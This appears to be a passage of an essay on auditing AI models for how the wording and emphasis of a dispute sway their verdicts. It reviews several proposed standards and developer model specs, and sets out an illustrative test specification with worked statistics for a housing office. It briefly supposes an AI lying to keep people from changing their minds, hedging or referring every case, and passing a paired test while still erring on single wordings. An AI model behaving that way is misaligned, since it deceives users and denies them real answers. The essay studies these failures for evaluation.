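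Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, offers a better version of symmetry for controversial topics. An answer is neutral if as many people as possible on each side would say that it fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage approving on both sides. If equal approval were the only condition, an answer that satisfied just 20 per cent of each side would count as neutral, even if another answer would satisfy 60 per cent of each. The definition suits a question about immigration policy better than a dispute between two people, where the party in the wrong may dislike a fair verdict.

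When two accounts contain the same facts, requiring a verdict to survive the other frame amounts to the first standard. If the verdicts on the tenant's account and the owner's account must each match the verdict on both accounts together, they must also match each other. A weaker standard would require only that the order of the two accounts not change the verdict. That would be enough for a mediator who always has both accounts, but it wouldn't protect a tenant who gives a chatbot only their own.

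It also works badly for the other two pairs. A model given "missed three" next to "made nine" can detect that they match, so it avoids the error in the test but still makes it when a user gives only one wording. With arguments, a verdict should change when the reply is better than the argument it answers.

Requiring a model to name the played-down considerations doesn't constrain its verdict. It could mention the mother's care home in both answers and still side with each writer in turn. For the equivalent pair, the only thing to name is the other figure. The requirement is still useful because it lets readers notice what an account plays down and weigh it themselves. But a stock sentence about the owner's "own financial pressures" would satisfy it. An auditor could test for this by deleting facts like the care home from many disputes. If the verdicts and stated confidence never change, the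 model is naming those facts without using them.

The last standard is that a model's stated confidence should reflect the instability that remains. If seven of ten retellings lead a model to side with the tenant, it should express about 70 per cent confidence in that verdict. This is sensible for a close dispute retold with the same facts. For the equivalent pair, however, the model would be presenting its own mistake as a difficulty in the case. The standard also doesn't suit cases where an argument is added, because the verdict after a good argument is better informed than the one before it, so the two shouldn't be averaged.

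A model that expresses 50 per cent confidence about everything would fail this standard wherever its verdicts all agree. An auditor would find it harder to fail a model that gives no verdict, because there is nothing to count. Any standard that rewards uncertainty therefore needs to limit hedging in clear cases.

### Checking that verdicts can change

None of the six standards requires a verdict to change when it should, so a model can meet most of them by ignoring the case. Stray describes a similar problem, in which an AI trained to have no effect on people's beliefs would lie to stop them from changing their minds.

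The remedy is a second test in which the auditor changes a relevant fact, such as whether the tenant lost his job or quit. Let c be the share of these changed-fact pairs in which the verdict changes, and let f be the share of same-facts pairs in which the verdict changes.

| Judge | c | f | c − f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "deny" | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Always hedges | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
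| Ideal | 100% | 0% | 100 |

The difference is zero for any judge that ignores the text, however stable its verdicts are. But an auditor should report both c and f. A model with c = 95 and f = 35 has the same difference as one with c = 60 and f = 0, but emphasis changes about a third of the first model's verdicts, while the second model's verdicts fail to reflect two-fifths of the facts that matter.

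A consistently prejudiced model could still do fairly well. If it requires an unusually strong excuse from tenants, a strong enough excuse will still change its verdict, and emphasis may never do so. To detect the prejudice, the auditor has to separate the pairs in which the changed facts should help the tenant from those in which they should help the owner. A model that changes its verdict in 95 per cent of the pairs that favour the owner but only 50 per cent of those that favour the tenant is plainly prejudiced against tenants.

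The test also depends on agreement about which facts are relevant. According to Sauter and Schirmer, Haas and colleagues (2026) call on researchers to address *moral multidimensionality*, the idea that moral decisions depend on a range of relevant moral and non-moral factors. On this view, it would be a mistake to use one stability score for everything. Sauter and Schirmer's own example is a law-abiding citizen who would not smuggle illegal medicine for a stranger but might do it for their own child. Many people think the relationship matters even though the drug is just as illegal and the patient just as ill, but a customs officer applying the law would be right to ignore it.

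### How strict should the standard be?

Elkins and Chun take the strictest position, that nobody should use a model for high-stakes decisions if rewording the question can reverse its answer. Two people with identical facts could ask whether to report a colleague and receive confident but opposite advice. An analyst's wording could determine the recommendation a committee sees without the committee knowing.

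The requirement that judgments stay the same across equivalent wordings is hard to dispute, since nothing justifies a reversal. But applied strictly, it could exclude all 16 models that Elkins and Chun audited, each of which shifted by more than chance would explain. In practice, they propose a milder approach in which different ranges of their sensitivity index would trigger different levels of internal oversight. This oversight would inform the formal assessments that regulators require without replacing them. The European Union's AI Act leaves room for such a scheme because, as Elkins and Chun note, it requires high-risk systems to be robust but doesn't define robustness to wording.

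They also found about twice as much sensitivity in financial and business dilemmas as in medical ones. This result is tentative because each domain had only two dilemmas, but if it holds, a model could deserve trust in one domain but not in another.

Sauter and Schirmer would limit a model's sensitivity to context according to its role, more strictly for a legal tool than for a personal assistant, so they don't treat every change of verdict as a fault. They report that newer OpenAI and Anthropic models respond less to added context than older ones, while newer Llama and DeepSeek models respond more. Whether either trend is an improvement depends on how the model is used.

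A model's role can't justify every change in its verdicts, though. The role may affect how much a daughter's distress should count, but "should not" means the same to a court and to a friend. Someone also has to choose the role. A landlords' association could tell its housing assistant to ignore hardship and call the result strictness. The people affected by the verdicts would need to know about that choice and have some way to contest it.

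Macmillan-Scott and colleagues want political evaluations to report a model's default stance, as well as how far and in which direction it moves. Reporting both would expose a model that looks moderate on average because it agrees with everyone, and also a stable model that always favours one party. The paper doesn't propose a pass mark, so someone deciding whether to use the model still has to judge how much movement is too much.

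These three proposals are compatible if each applies to a different part of the problem. A model should be disqualified from high-stakes use if its rate of reversals on equivalent wordings is clearly above the noise floor. The model's role should determine how much emphasis may change its judgments and which facts count. Developers should publish the figures whatever the limits are.

### What developers commit to

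OpenAI's Model Spec is the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026, the company announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the Spec around five values, so that models could exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

The most relevant provision concerns objectivity. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one just because it thinks they would like to hear it. A tenant who opens with his lost job has probably revealed which answer he wants, but the model shouldn't favor him for that reason.

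This implies a limit on why a model's verdict may shift toward the side an account emphasizes, but not on how far it may shift. If the tenant's account makes his hardship seem weightier, the model may side with him without guessing at what he wants. An auditor who sees only the verdict can't tell whether the model gave the hardship more weight or guessed at the tenant's wishes.

The new Spec also supports pointing out facts that a prompt plays down. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that lets the model raise relevant information or overlooked consequences "when appropriate", for instance before a user sends an angry email. The model must not treat its prediction of what the user would decide as the user's decision. The passage permits raising these points more than it requires it, and the example concerns a user's own choice, not a dispute with someone else.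 An earlier update, listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which is relevant to slanted policy questions.

The previous autumn's version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) is more specific about hedging. Under it, models should answer straightforwardly where there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view. For example, a model would violate the Spec if it called whether tall people should be allowed to play sports a complex question. On a contested question, such as whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, the model should give a balanced answer by default. This version also counts deliberately withholding information as a form of lying if the information would materially change the user's understanding.

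Together, these rules would require a model to give the same verdict in clear cases and to present both sides' considerations in contested ones. When a user insists that the model pick a side in a debate, the document allows it to reply that it is flipping an imaginary coin. A forced-choice test on contested questions could therefore record a reversal half the time in a model that was following the document.

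The dispute over the flat falls between the clear and contested cases, because the parties want a judgment on one party's conduct and reasonable people could disagree about it. Mowshowitz considers the old and new versions broadly similar, but complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Close disputes, where emphasis has the most influence, are difficult cases of this kind.

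OpenAI has argued for leaving some moral questions open because training models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But a company can decline to decide how much weight a tenant's hardship should get and still require its model to give it the same weight in both accounts of the same facts.

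OpenAI also tests how well its models follow the document, using a suite described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). A test like this would need to compare answers in pairs to detect framing effects. If a grader reads one answer at a time, two opposite verdicts on the flat could each look reasonable.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the focus on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how its Claude models should act and why. A focus on character fits the idea that a good judge responds to relevant facts and resists the rest, so it comes closest to a limit on emphasis combined with the companion test. But it does not specify how many reversals are compatible with good character. Anthropic's published even-handedness test is easier to turn into a number, but it measures something closer to symmetry between opposing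 requests.

### A specification for one use

Suppose a council's housing office receives 1,000 disputes a year over notices to leave. A model reads one party's account and recommends upholding the notice, cancelling it or referring the case to an officer. Under the office's rule, a notice is valid after three missed payments unless the tenant had a good reason for missing them.

An auditor assembles 800 past disputes and has people check that the two accounts of each dispute contain the same facts. The model has to meet all of the pass marks below, which are illustrative.

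| Test | What the auditor does | Illustrative pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent wording | Replaces "missed three" with "made nine", and "uphold the notice?" with "cancel the notice?" | Verdicts conflict at most 1 percentage point more often than when the identical prompt runs twice |
| Direction of emphasis | Compares the tenant's account with the owner's | The average gap, including its margin of error, is below 5 points |
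| Reversals | Uses the same two accounts | The flip rate is at most 5 points above the paraphrase baseline |
| Other frame | Shows both accounts in each order | The average gap between the orders is below 3 points |
| Added argument | Adds arguments that officers have rated strong or weak | Strong arguments change more verdicts than weak ones, and weak ones move the average by less than 3 points |
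| Changed fact | Changes a fact that decides the case, favouring each party in half the pairs | Both verdicts are right in 95 per cent of pairs, with at most 3 points between the parties |
| Played-down facts | Checks the explanation against a list | It names the main facts on both sides in 95 per cent of cases |
| Referral | Separates clear cases from those on which officers disagree | The model refers at most 5 per cent of the clear cases and at least 80 per cent of the others |

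For the changed-fact test, the auditor could lower the number of missed payments from three to two, and the model should then cancel the notice. The auditor could also change "lost his job" to "walked out of his job". If that removes the tenant's good reason, the change should favour the owner. A model that always upholds the notice would fail this test, and one that refers every case would fail the last test.

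The mix of cases also matters, because almost any model would look stable on one-sided disputes. Sauter and Schirmer use boundary mass, the share of cases in which the probability of one choice is within a set distance of 50 per cent. The auditor should publish this figure with the results and check that it is similar for the office's real disputes.

The 5-point limit on direction means that, in a year of 1,000 disputes, fewer than 50 more tenants would win if tenants wrote every account than if owners did. To apply it, count a verdict for the tenant as 1, a verdict for the owner as 0 and a referral as one half. Suppose 40 of the 800 disputes go to the tenant on his account and to the owner on hers, 16 do the reverse, and the rest stay the same. The gap is

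(40 − 16) / 800 = 3.0 points

and its standard error is

√((56/800 − 0.03²) / 800) ≈ 0.93 points

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 1.2 to 4.8 points, so the model passes this test. If the auditor had used only 400 disputes and found the same rates, the interval would have reached 5.6 points and the model would have failed until the office tested more cases.
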